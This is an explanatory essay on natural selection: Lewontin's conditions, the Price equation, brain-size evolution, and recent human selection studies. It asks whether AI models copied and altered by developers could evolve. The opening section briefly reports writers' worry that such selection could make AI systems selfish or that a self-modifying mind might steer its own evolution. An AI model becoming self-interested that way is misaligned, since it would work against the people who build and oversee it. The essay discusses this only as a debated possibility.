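# Does evolution select for intelligence, and would artificial minds face natural selection?

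## What does it take for something to evolve by natural selection?

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because its members differ in heritable ways that affect how many offspring, or copies, each leaves. Charles Darwin proposed it in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) to explain how living things came to fit their surroundings so well. Biologists attribute eyes, wings and brains to natural selection and mutation working together over very long periods.

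The same process may matter for artificial intelligence. Developers copy AI models (trained systems whose behaviour depends on large sets of learned numbers, called weights), alter them, keep the versions that do well and drop the rest. Some writers conclude that selection will shape these systems much as it shaped animals, and worry that it will make them selfish. Critics answer that people decide which systems get copied, or that a mind able to rewrite itself could stop its own evolution. A few writers doubt that a mind without an evolved wish to live would try to keep existing. All of them rely on a general theory of selection, which biologists and philosophers developed mostly with organisms in mind.

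### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual statement of the theory comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ from one another, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too. Lewontin wrote that the population will change while all three principles hold.

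Lewontin was explicit about how little his argument assumed. Either genes or culture could carry the resemblance between parent and offspring. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and he considered molecules, parts of cells, whole cells, populations and species in turn.

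His best non-living example is an experiment by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues. They put RNA in a test tube with raw materials and an enzyme that copies RNA. Copying mistakes produced mutant molecules, and under some conditions the mutants multiplied faster than the original. One of them resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes, so 41 minutes of unrestricted growth would have increased its numbers relative to the original more than a thousandfold. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The RNA relied on an enzyme supplied by the experimenters, so something can evolve even if other things do the copying, which is relevant to software.

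Lewontin's third principle first required fitness to be heritable, but he later reworded it to require heritable traits. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains why the first wording is too strict. If tall parents have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproduction after that. He defines evolution by natural selection as change due to heritable variation that causes different rates of reproduction. Heritable here means only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the population. The variation need not be random. Selection can act on changes that already tend to be useful, although it then explains less of the result.

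### Fitness, luck and passengers

Fitness is the expected number of offspring or copies a variant leaves, relative to its rivals. The expected number can differ from the actual number. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of Godfrey-Smith's textbook on the philosophy of biology, gives the example of an organism with an even chance of leaving no offspring or ten. Its expected number is five, although it will never leave exactly five.

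Drift is change that results from chance differences in reproduction. If the tall members of a population leave more offspring by chance, average height rises just as it would under selection. Godfrey-Smith's definition therefore requires that differences in the trait partly cause the differences in reproduction. This requirement also excludes traits that change only because they are correlated with another trait under selection. In his example, individuals with a high value of a useful trait X also have a high value of a causally inert trait Z. Both averages rise, but only X rises because of its effects. So the spread of a trait is, by itself, weak evidence that the trait helps its bearers.

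Fitness also depends on how quickly organisms reproduce, so counting offspring is not enough to measure it. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, one every day and the other every second day. Every individual of either type leaves exactly two offspring. But the first type doubles daily while the second grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day, so the first soon makes up nearly the whole population.

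### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average trait into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is an individual's value of some trait, $w$ is the number of offspring or copies it leaves, a bar marks the population average, and $E$ is the average over all parents. $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its offspring. The first term contains the covariance of $w$ and $z$, which is positive when individuals with high values of the trait leave more copies. The second term measures how far offspring differ from their parents, weighting each parent by the number of copies it leaves.

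An AI agent is a model with instructions, tools and memory that works on a task over many steps. In an example with four agents, the trait is how many times an agent tries a failing task before giving up. Each agent leaves some copies and is then deleted.

| Agent | Attempts, z | Copies left, w | Average z of its copies | Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
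| 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 | −1 |

The average agent makes 5 attempts ($z$) and leaves 2 copies ($w$). The covariance is the average product of each agent's distance from the mean $w$ and its distance from the mean $z$. The four products are 3, 1, 0 and 6, so the covariance is 2.5. Dividing by the mean of 2 copies gives a selection term of +1.25. Only agent 4 contributes to the second term, because its four copies each make one fewer attempt than it does. Its $w\,\Delta z$ is −4, which averages to −1 across the four agents, and dividing by 2 gives −0.5. The population's average should therefore rise by 0.75, from 5 to 5.75. The eight copies make 2, 4, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 7 attempts, which also average 5.75.

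If agent 4's copies average 5.5 attempts instead of 7, the second term becomes −1.25. This bias in the copying exactly cancels selection, so the average does not change, even though the agents vary, persistent agents leave more copies, and those copies are still on the whole more persistent than copies of agents that give up early. Godfrey-Smith uses similar cases to show that Lewontin's conditions do not guarantee change.

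The equation only records how a population changed, so it holds for any population. The covariance would be the same whether Agent 4 left four copies because persistence helps agents get copied or because someone happened to click on it.

### How fast a small advantage spreads

For prediction, biologists use simpler models that assume exact copying. Suppose a population contains two types, A and B, and let $p$ be A's share of it. After one generation that share is

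$$p' = \frac{p\,w_A}{p\,w_A + (1-p)\,w_B}$$

The arithmetic is easier with the odds, meaning the ratio of A to B. Each generation multiplies the odds by $w_A/w_B$, so if A leaves 10% more copies than B, the odds grow by a factor of 1.1. Starting from one in a million, A reaches half the population when $1.1^t$ is about a million, which gives $t = \ln(1{,}000{,}000)/\ln(1.1)$, or about 145 generations.

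The variant stays rare for most of that time. It takes about 97 generations to reach 1% of the population, 48 more to reach half, and another 48 to reach 99%. With a 1% advantage, reaching half takes nearly 1,400 generations, while a variant that leaves twice as many copies needs only 20. The 145 generations it takes to reach half here would last about 3,600 years for a species that breeds at 25, and under five months for something copied once a day.

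The wait grows only logarithmically as the starting share falls, so starting at one in a billion instead of one in a million adds about 73 generations. Still, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves for its own model of fixed inherited behaviours that adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best-suited individuals are rare enough at the start. The formula ignores drift, which matters most when a variant is new. In a population of a million, one in a million is a single individual. If that individual and its descendants each leave a random number of copies, drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.1, the line dies out about 82% of the time despite its advantage.

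A variant that does become common changes what can appear next. In a textbook chapter, Godfrey-Smith argues that selection helps create new traits by multiplying the individuals in which the next useful mutation can occur. This is his answer to critics of Darwin who have called selection a sieve that can discard but not create. Suppose the population in the example above is a billion, and a further improvement needs the first variant plus one more mutation, which occurs in one copy in a million. While 1,000 individuals carry the first variant, the improvement should appear about once in a thousand generations. Once half a billion carry it, the improvement should appear about 500 times in every generation. An eye takes many such steps, so mutation alone would have almost no chance of assembling one.

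### What is being counted

The unit of selection is the thing whose copies biologists count, and selection can act on several units at once. Lewontin describes a gene in house mice, labelled *t*, that gets into about 85% of the effective sperm of males who carry one copy, instead of the expected 50%, so it spreads fast among sperm. Males with two copies are sterile, so selection among individual mice works against *t*. Selection among groups also works against it, because mouse groups are small, with one or two males dominating each territory, and when all the males in a group are sterile, the group dies out and its *t* genes are lost.

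The myxoma virus, which Australia introduced to control rabbits, is a simpler example of selection on groups. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Over the years it grew milder, although a milder virus had no advantage over a harsher one inside the same rabbit. Mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits but do not bite dead ones. Each rabbit held a separate population of virus, and the deadliest populations died with their hosts before they could spread.

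Lewontin expected selection on groups to be weak in most cases. Selection acts faster when its units reproduce and die more often, and a group usually outlives many of its members. Possible units of selection in AI include models, prompts and companies, which are replaced at very different rates.

Some theorists think natural selection involves two kinds of entity. David Hull distinguished replicators, which pass on their structure in copies, from interactors, whose interactions with the environment determine which replicators get copied. In human evolution, genes would be the replicators and bodies the interactors. Godfrey-Smith once found this distinction helpful but later rejected it as a general account, because Lewontin's conditions require only one kind of entity, the members of a population, which must vary, inherit traits and differ in how much they reproduce.

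### Breeders and circumstances

In a breeder setting, people decide who reproduces and by what standard, while in an ecosystem setting variants spread by their own success with nobody choosing among them. Godfrey-Smith does not regard the contrast between natural and artificial selection as theoretically important within biology, and he points out that preference and choice play a part in many cases that everyone calls natural. A stricter definition would reserve "natural selection" for processes that no agent steers towards a goal, which would exclude dog breeding. The Price equation applies unchanged to dog breeding under either definition, but fitness ($w$) there depends on the breeder, who can change the standard next season or stop breeding altogether.

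Trial-and-error learning is less like biological evolution. When an action works, the animal's brain registers the good result and generates similar behaviour later, but the action itself does not reproduce. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter distinguishes this kind of retention, which a central system manages, from cases in which successful variants themselves reproduce. It also allows for mixtures of the two, probably including human culture.

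### More and less Darwinian populations

In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith asks how far a population meets the conditions for evolution by natural selection, rather than whether it does, because there are mixtures and borderline cases. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists the dimensions that Godfrey-Smith proposed, though Godfrey-Smith called the list incomplete: how faithfully traits are inherited, how much variation there is, how much individuals compete, how much success depends on an individual's intrinsic character (such as having long limbs, rather than escaping a lightning strike), and how smooth the fitness landscape is. On a smooth landscape, small changes in a trait bring small changes in fitness.

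*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of the book with replies, shows that low scores disrupt the process in different ways. If heredity is too unreliable, copying mistakes break up adaptations faster than selection can accumulate them. If success hardly depends on intrinsic character, the population drifts. On a rugged fitness landscape, the population gets stuck at a mediocre arrangement because no path of small improvements leads to a better one. If there is too little variation, selection has nothing to act on.

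Whether natural selection requires competition is disputed. Lewontin used bacteria to show that selection can occur without it, whereas *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that reproductive competition is a core attribute of the clearest cases of natural selection. The two positions are compatible, since Lewontin was describing the minimum that selection requires. When resources are limited, one type can increase only if another declines, so a type's survival depends on how well it does relative to others.

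Populations can also move along these dimensions. The cells of an animal's body descend from free-living cells that competed with one another. In the body, whether a cell has descendants in the next generation depends mainly on whether it is in the germ line, the tissue that produces eggs and sperm, and hardly at all on its own traits. Godfrey-Smith calls this shift de-Darwinizing. Cancer shows that the shift is incomplete. The dispute over AI depends partly on whether people could produce a similar shift in software.

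O'Connor doubts that anyone could measure a population's place in this scheme. She points out that a fitness landscape that is moderately smooth throughout could have the same average smoothness as one that is half flat and half jagged, yet populations on the two would evolve quite differently. Godfrey-Smith concedes that the scheme is imprecise and offers it as an aid to thinking, which is all it can be used for.

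### Machines as candidates, 1863 to 1991

In June 1863, less than four years after the *Origin* appeared, the English writer Samuel Butler applied the theory to machines in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter published in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, developing far faster than animals or plants, and predicted that humans would become to them what horses and dogs are to humans. He also saw that the comparison was weak because machines would depend on people to continue their species until they had reproductive organs of their own. He ended, perhaps not quite seriously, by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

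In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann studied how a machine could reproduce. He wanted to know why machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and evolve into more complex forms (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). His design had a constructor that builds whatever a coded tape describes, a copier that duplicates the tape, and a controller that runs the two in order and gives the new machine the duplicate. If the tape describes all three parts, the machine builds another like itself, including the tape. Any change to the tape then passes to all later generations, so the design provides heritable variation as well as reproduction. Von Neumann believed that machines below a critical size could build only simpler machines, but that above that size the process "can become explosive".

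His standard is stricter than Lewontin's. Zhang and colleagues note that copying a computer file is not self-reproduction, because an operating system does the copying. Spiegelman's RNA did not copy itself either, but it still evolved.

According to Lo and Zhao, the physicist Doyne Farmer and his co-author Alletta Belin argued in a 1991 essay on artificial life that artificial organisms might one day direct their own evolution instead of leaving it to people. They expected that evolution would then be much faster, because the organisms would directly pass on what they had learned and new variants would be designed instead of arising at random. Neither feature would exclude the organisms from the theory of natural selection, since Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random.

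## Does evolution select for intelligence?

Lewontin's three conditions don't favour clever organisms over simple ones. Bacteria meet them without a brain and far outnumber animals. Biologists usually say that selection favours intelligence only where its benefits to an animal's reproduction outweigh its drawbacks. They agree fairly well about the drawbacks but much less about the benefits. They also have no direct way to measure intelligence across species, which makes evidence on either side hard to interpret.

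### What biologists measure

Biologists estimate intelligence indirectly, from how quickly an animal learns, whether it can solve an unfamiliar problem, and how large its brain is for its body. An animal's motivation also affects how it does on learning tests. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, a study of guppies (small tropical fish), used only females because males are hard to motivate with food. A male that fails such a test may not care about the reward. Results on problem-solving tests also depend on the animal's body, since a latched box is easier to open with hands than with hooves.

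Most studies across species use brain size because it is easier to compare than intelligence and fossil skulls preserve it. Large animals tend to have large brains, so researchers usually work with relative brain size, which is how far a brain exceeds the typical size for an animal of that body size. A drawback is that a species will look more intelligent if it evolves a smaller body and keeps the same brain.

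*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) gives two reasons to think that larger brains made human ancestors cleverer. Larger-brained species tend to have more neurons, and artificial neural networks of a given design perform better with more parameters, the adjustable numbers that correspond roughly to synapses. Both reasons concern the total number of neurons or parameters, so they support absolute brain size more than relative brain size as a measure of intelligence.

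### What a brain costs

Brain tissue uses about ten times as much energy per kilogram as most other body tissue. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) gives its maintenance needs as 313 megajoules per kilogram a year, compared with 30 for ordinary body tissue. At that rate, a 1.3 kg brain, about the average for a woman, needs roughly 407 megajoules a year, or 270 kilocalories a day. In a 50 kg body, that brain would make up less than 3% of the weight but use more than a fifth of the maintenance energy.

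Large brains also take time to grow. *Why big brains?* (2021), a comparison of primates and carnivores, found that species with larger brains offset the demands of a larger brain by developing for longer and having fewer young, and also live longer. Slower reproduction lowers fitness, so a long childhood has to lead to enough extra offspring later to make up for the delay.

Learning has drawbacks. Gathering information takes time, can expose an animal to predators and may produce wrong answers, according to *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence*, which discusses why animals of the same species behave differently. An animal that has to learn also makes mistakes that a reliable instinct would have prevented. Learning may still benefit the animal overall. The same work cites an experiment by Reuven Dukas and Elizabeth Bernays in which grasshoppers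 that learned better grew faster.

### What the benefit might be

One group of explanations attributes intelligence to diet. Fruit is harder to find than leaves because it ripens in different places at different times, and it often has a tough skin, so a fruit-eater has more use for memory and planning. The social brain hypothesis instead attributes intelligence to group life, in which an animal has to keep track of allies and rivals. If the rivals become cleverer too, selection can push all of them to put more energy into their brains without leaving any of them better off.

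Other biologists think brains protect animals against changes in their surroundings, because an animal that can work out a new response may survive when its usual food runs out. According to a cultural explanation, a larger brain is more useful in a species whose members learn from one another, because they have more to learn.

The argument about changing surroundings depends heavily on how often they change, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a larger brain reduces its bearers' number of offspring by 4% in every generation but raises it by 20% in generations when the usual food fails. The ratio of large-brained to small-brained individuals is then multiplied by 0.96 in an ordinary generation and by 0.96 × 1.2, or about 1.15, in a bad one. These effects balance when the food fails in about 22% of generations. Large brains spread if it fails more often and decline if it fails less often.

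Researchers have tried to choose among the explanations by comparing species. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien and colleagues (2017) examined more than 140 primate species, over three times as many as earlier studies, and controlled for body size and how closely the species are related. They sorted the species by diet and measured social life by group size, social system and mating system. Of these measures, only diet predicted brain size, and fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

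Later studies again linked social life to brain size. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) reached the conclusion in its title by estimating the effects of adaptation and shared ancestry together. In *Why big brains?*, diet appeared in all of the best-fitting models for primates, but the study also linked whole-brain volume to two measures of sociality.

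In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 published analyses. They found that sociality correlates with absolute brain volume and with the size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of its complex processing, while diet correlates with relative brain size. This may explain much of the disagreement, because which explanation a study supports depends partly on the brain measure it uses as a stand-in for intelligence.

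The results for carnivores also depend on the choice of measure. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* found no link between sociality and overall relative brain size, although more social species had larger cerebrums for their size. An earlier study had reported a link between sociality and whole-brain size, but the link disappeared when other researchers left out the dog family. Bears and the weasel family are mostly solitary but have fairly large brains.

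Even a consistent correlation would not show what made brains larger. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that larger brains may have evolved for some other reason and then allowed animals to live in larger groups or less stable places. They also doubt that comparisons with other species can explain human brain size, because whatever enlarged the brains of other primates may not have enlarged ours.

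### Breeding for brains and for learning

Experimenters can get closer to causes by selecting for a trait themselves and seeing what else changes. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes how Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues did this with guppies. They set up three stocks of 75 breeding pairs and bred two lines from each stock, one for larger brains and one for smaller brains, relative to body length. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two clutches first. They then bred from the offspring of the parents with the most extreme brain sizes, using the top and bottom 25% of pairs in the first generation and the 30 most extreme pairs after that.

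Brain size responded quickly to selection. The lines differed by 9% after two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. By the fifth generation they differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in the number of neurons. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) report that large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a learning task. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found that males from the large-brained lines learned the way through a maze to a female faster.

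The trade-off for the large-brained lines was smaller guts and fewer offspring. The smaller guts fit the expensive tissue hypothesis, which holds that an animal can support a larger brain only by using less energy for other energy-intensive tissue or for reproduction.

How much cleverer the fish became is disputed. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the first learning task showed that larger brains improve learning, and Kotrschal and colleagues defended their interpretation. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* later reported that, among 96 females from the seventh generation, brain size did not predict how a fish went about learning a task in which the correct choice kept switching.

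The loss of offspring matters more for the general question. Larger brains spread in these lines because the experimenters decided which fish bred. If the fish had bred freely in the same tanks, larger brains would probably have declined. But guppies in a tank have no predators and are fed regularly, so the experiment is a better test of a large brain's disadvantages than of its benefits in a river.

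Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected fruit flies for their ability to learn. They offered the flies two fruit-flavoured media to lay eggs on, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they offered both without quinine and raised the next generation from eggs laid on the medium that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered the difference left more descendants. After about 15 generations, the flies were clearly better at avoiding the medium that had been bitter hours earlier, and they also did better with flavours their ancestors had never encountered. In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that, when food was short, larvae from the populations with improved learning competed less well than larvae from control populations. The competition did not test learning, so the disadvantage seems to come from having the ability rather than from using it.

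Other experiments found smaller drawbacks to better learning. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitic wasps from lines bred for fast learning with wasps from control lines and found no difference in lifespan, body fat or number of eggs. But when the researchers stopped selecting for fast learning, the wasps' learning gradually fell back towards its original level, faster than in lines where they had only weakened the selection. The researchers take this as a sign of a small disadvantage that their measurements missed. Even a small disadvantage can eventually eliminate a trait if nothing offsets it.

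### Was the human brain selected for?

Brain size in the human lineage roughly tripled over the past four million years. This happened once and nobody can rerun it, so González-Forero has tried to reproduce it in a mathematical model.

The model follows a population of females who reproduce without males. Each female's genes determine how she divides her energy at each age among her brain, her ovarian follicles (which contain the eggs) and the rest of her body. Her brain learns and stores skills, which help her get energy from her surroundings, and she uses that energy to grow. Her fertility is proportional to her number of mature follicles. Her chance of surviving from one age to the next never changes.

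A 2018 version of the model calculated only the endpoint of evolution. As González-Forero summarises it, brains of human size evolved when females faced mostly ecological challenges, such as foraging alone, and when they kept benefiting from further learning, as they might in a population with a growing stock of knowledge. Competition between individuals led to arms races in brain size, but the resulting brains used too much energy for a human-sized brain to be a stable outcome. Cooperation favoured smaller brains, because a female could rely on her partner's skills instead of spending energy on growing a large brain herself. These results count against the social brain hypothesis, at least in the simple form the model includes.

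The 2024 version follows evolution step by step. Adult brains grow from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg, and the model also reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven species in or near the human lineage. Average brain size at a given age, $\bar x_b$, changes according to

$$\frac{d\bar x_b}{d\tau}=\iota\sum_j L_{b,j}\,\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial x_{r,j}}$$

Here $\tau$ is evolutionary time, $\iota$ reflects the supply of mutations, and $x_{r,j}$ is the amount of follicle tissue at age $j$. The derivative on the right is the gain in fitness from slightly more follicle tissue at that age, with everything else held fixed. $L_{b,j}$ measures how closely inherited differences in brain size and in follicle tissue at age $j$ are associated. The equation has no term for a direct effect of the brain on fitness, so if every $L_{b,j}$ were zero, brain size would not evolve. In the simulation, larger brains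 were associated with more follicles late in reproductive life, so selection for follicles also enlarged the brain.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles conclude that the size of the human brain could be a "spandrel or by-product" of selection for fertility. Large brains would then seem to have spread only because they were linked to a selected trait, like the inert trait in Godfrey-Smith's example, and it would be wrong to say that evolution selected for them. In the guppy experiment, the change in males' sexual traits was clearly a by-product, because Kotrschal and colleagues chose fish by brain size alone.

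The brain in González-Forero's model is one of the causes of reproduction, not a passenger of that kind, because it supplies skills, which bring in energy, which grows follicles. González-Forero also calculates this whole effect, which he calls total selection, and finds that at the start of the simulation it favours larger brains throughout life. He does not treat it as the explanation, because it combines selection with the way bodies develop, and because a change of ecology in the model acts only through development. But by the same standard, teeth and eyes that raised fertility only by helping an animal eat would not be selected for either. Godfrey-Smith requires only that differences in a trait partly cause differences in reproduction, and the model's brains meet that requirement.

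The model also assumes that there is no direct selection on the brain, since it makes fertility depend only on follicles and keeps survival constant. If cleverer females were better at escaping predators, selection would act directly on the brain. The simulation does show that human-sized brains can evolve without direct selection.

The result also depends on the starting point. Under the conditions that produced human brains, a simulated population with different ancestral genes evolved to have no brain at all. González-Forero says the model illustrates why human brain size could have evolved but does not establish why it did. An earlier study concluded the opposite, that selection for brain size must have driven the increase, but it assumed that selection on other traits did not matter.

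### Brains that shrank

If intelligence spreads only when it gives a net advantage, brains should shrink when that advantage disappears, and some have. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats and sheep, lived on Mallorca and Menorca with no large predators. Its brain was about half the size expected for a similar animal of its weight. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain about a third as large as ours. It is a less certain example of shrinkage because its ancestors may already have had small brains when they arrived. Archaeologists have found stone tools with its remains, so its brain size may be a poor guide to its intelligence. Island life doesn't always shrink brains, since birds on oceanic islands tend to have larger brains than their mainland relatives.

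Domesticated animals show the same trend over a much shorter time. Allowing for body size, pigs have brains about a third smaller than those of wild boar, and dogs have smaller brains than wolves. People feed these animals and keep predators away, so they may have less use for a brain that takes a lot of energy to run. But breeders have also selected for tameness, and smaller brains may be a side effect of that. Breeders have often changed body size too, which complicates the comparison.

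Researchers disagree about whether human brains have shrunk recently. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated a decline to about 3,000 years ago and suggested that it happened because people in large societies could rely on knowledge held by others. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decline, arguing that the sample contained too many recent skulls to fix a date. Even a real decline would not show that people had become less intelligent, or that selection had caused it, because nutrition and body size also affect brain size.

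### Selection in recent human history

Ancient DNA lets researchers track gene variants through time instead of inferring the past from skulls. For traits that depend on many genes, they use a polygenic score, which adds up a person's variants, each weighted by its association with the trait in living people. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. Migration, like selection, changes how common variants are, so the team tested whether the date when people lived predicted their variants better than their relatedness to one another did.

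Over ten thousand years, the average genetic score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the selection happened before about 2,000 years ago. It was spread across so much of the genome that Akbari and colleagues had to remove hundreds of regions before the signals disappeared.

A hidden difference in ancestry could produce a false trend of this kind. To check, Akbari and colleagues recalculated the schooling result with weights from East Asian studies, where any such bias should be unrelated to European ancestry, and the rise remained. Weights from studies within families, which separate a person's own genes from the effects of family background, gave weaker support for a rise. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also reports a rise in a score for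 general cognition among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, but a part of the score linked to language stayed flat.

It is much less clear what selection was acting on. Intelligence tests and schools did not exist for most of this period, and Akbari and colleagues warn that the scores need not reflect selection on the traits they predict today. The variants that raise the cognitive scores overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection on metabolism could have raised the scores as a side effect. Akbari and colleagues also found no sign of selection on variants linked to brain volume.

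In twentieth-century Iceland, by contrast, people with more of the genetic variants associated with education had fewer children. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, compared polygenic scores for education with numbers of children among 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men, mainly because people with higher scores started families later. When births to mothers aged 21 or younger are left out, women with high scores had as many children as women with low scores. Most of the difference remained when Kong and colleagues compared women with the same amount of schooling, so time spent in education was not the whole explanation.

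People with high scores also tended to live longer, but this did not make up for having fewer children. Kong and colleagues estimate that the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. That is roughly 16 times as fast as the ancient rise in the schooling score, and at that rate the decline would undo the rise in a little over 600 years. The comparison is rough because the two studies weighted the variants differently.

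The likely effect on measured intelligence is small. Kong and colleagues calculate that the fall in the score would lower average IQ by 0.038 points per decade. Because the score explains only 3.74% of the variation in education, they also estimate the effect of the full genetic component, which they assume explains 30%. If the missing variants behave like the measured ones, the loss is 0.30 points per decade. Between 1932 and 1978, IQ scores rose about ten times as fast as that, by about 3 points per decade. Most researchers attribute this rise, known as the Flynn effect, to changes in living conditions.

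Kong and colleagues expect both the size and the direction of the selection to change with social conditions. Selection can even run in opposite directions for men and women in the same society. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) found this for educational attainment, as several studies from the Nordic countries had. These studies measured schooling rather than genes, and the two measures can give opposite results. Icelandic men with more schooling had slightly more children, while those with higher genetic scores had fewer.

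Nearly all of this evidence comes from people of European descent. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) extends the search for selected variants to 7,244 people from five world regions, including Africa, South Asia and the Americas. The scores would be harder to extend, because their weights come from people who grew up with modern schools and tests, most of them in Europe and North America.

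## Was the evolution of human-level intelligence likely or a fluke?

Selection can favour intelligence in many species without tending to produce anything like a human mind. Even if clever crows raise more chicks than dull ones, crows may never invent writing. Much of the argument about whether human-level intelligence was likely comes from people interested in life on other planets, who often define such intelligence as the ability to build a radio telescope. By that definition, it has evolved once on Earth, as far as anyone knows, in about four billion years of life.

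### Intelligence that evolved more than once

In convergent evolution, separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. Flight, for example, evolved in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. A trait that evolves repeatedly probably doesn't depend on an extraordinary accident. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris collected many cases of convergence and argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that something like humans was bound to evolve.

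Intelligence below the human level seems to have evolved independently several times. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) note in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. Yet octopuses use tools, and they have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, seem comparable in intelligence to the great apes. Dolphins evolved very large brains for their bodies after their line separated from ours about 85 million years ago. The great apes are weaker evidence because they share nearly all their evolutionary history with us.

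It used to be harder to tell whether crows and parrots evolved their intelligence separately from mammals. Birds and mammals descend from a lizard-like animal that lived 320 million years ago, and both could have inherited the circuits behind their intelligence from it. In February 2025 the journal *Science* published several studies of the pallium, the brain region that includes the neocortex in mammals. The studies compared cell types across species and traced how the circuits form in embryos. *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, a statement from Ikerbasque, the Basque research foundation that employs one of the scientists, reports that most of the excitatory neurons, which carry information through the pallium, evolved in new ways in each group. Only a few cell types in birds closely resemble those of mammals, according to the statement.

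Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes the studies as the best evidence yet that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately. The circuits still ended up surprisingly similar. Specialists disagree about which of two older theories of bird brains the results support, and one scientist who worked on the studies thinks both were partly right.

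### The case for a fluke

Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that replaying the "tape of life" from the start would almost certainly not produce anything like human intelligence. The biologist Ernst Mayr made a similar case in a 1995 debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan. Mayr said that only one of the perhaps 50 billion species that have lived on Earth evolved high intelligence. Sagan replied that there might be many routes to intelligence, each unlikely, which together make it probable.

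Sagan also thought the fossil record showed an overall trend towards intelligence, because relative brain size has risen over the past 200 million years in the line leading to humans. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, objects that this line is a biased sample. Tracing any species' most extreme trait back through its ancestors will show a trend towards that trait. Elephant ancestry, for example, would show noses getting longer over the same period. Most of the groups that branched off from our line, including monkeys and other apes, kept roughly the same relative brain size afterwards.

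Birds and dolphins are exceptions, and Lineweaver attributes their larger brains to shared ancestry. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for only about 8% of the history of life. Heads seem to have evolved only once, and both groups started with the same kinds of neurons and the same genes for building a head, so they could enlarge their brains by similar changes. Convergence between them is therefore much weaker evidence about how life in general evolves than about how vertebrate brains evolve.

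Octopuses only partly weaken this objection. They evolved large brains from a far simpler starting point than birds did, but they still started with neurons. The evidence therefore fits the view that intelligence like a crow's evolves fairly easily once animals have nervous systems, but that nervous systems themselves may have arisen by luck.

There are no known examples of convergent evolution from crow-level to human-level intelligence. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without developing technology, though they may have had little chance to, since they live underwater and have no hands. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) adds that the longest-surviving lineages have no general intelligence. This is good evidence that a lineage can last without general intelligence, but poor evidence about how often it evolves.

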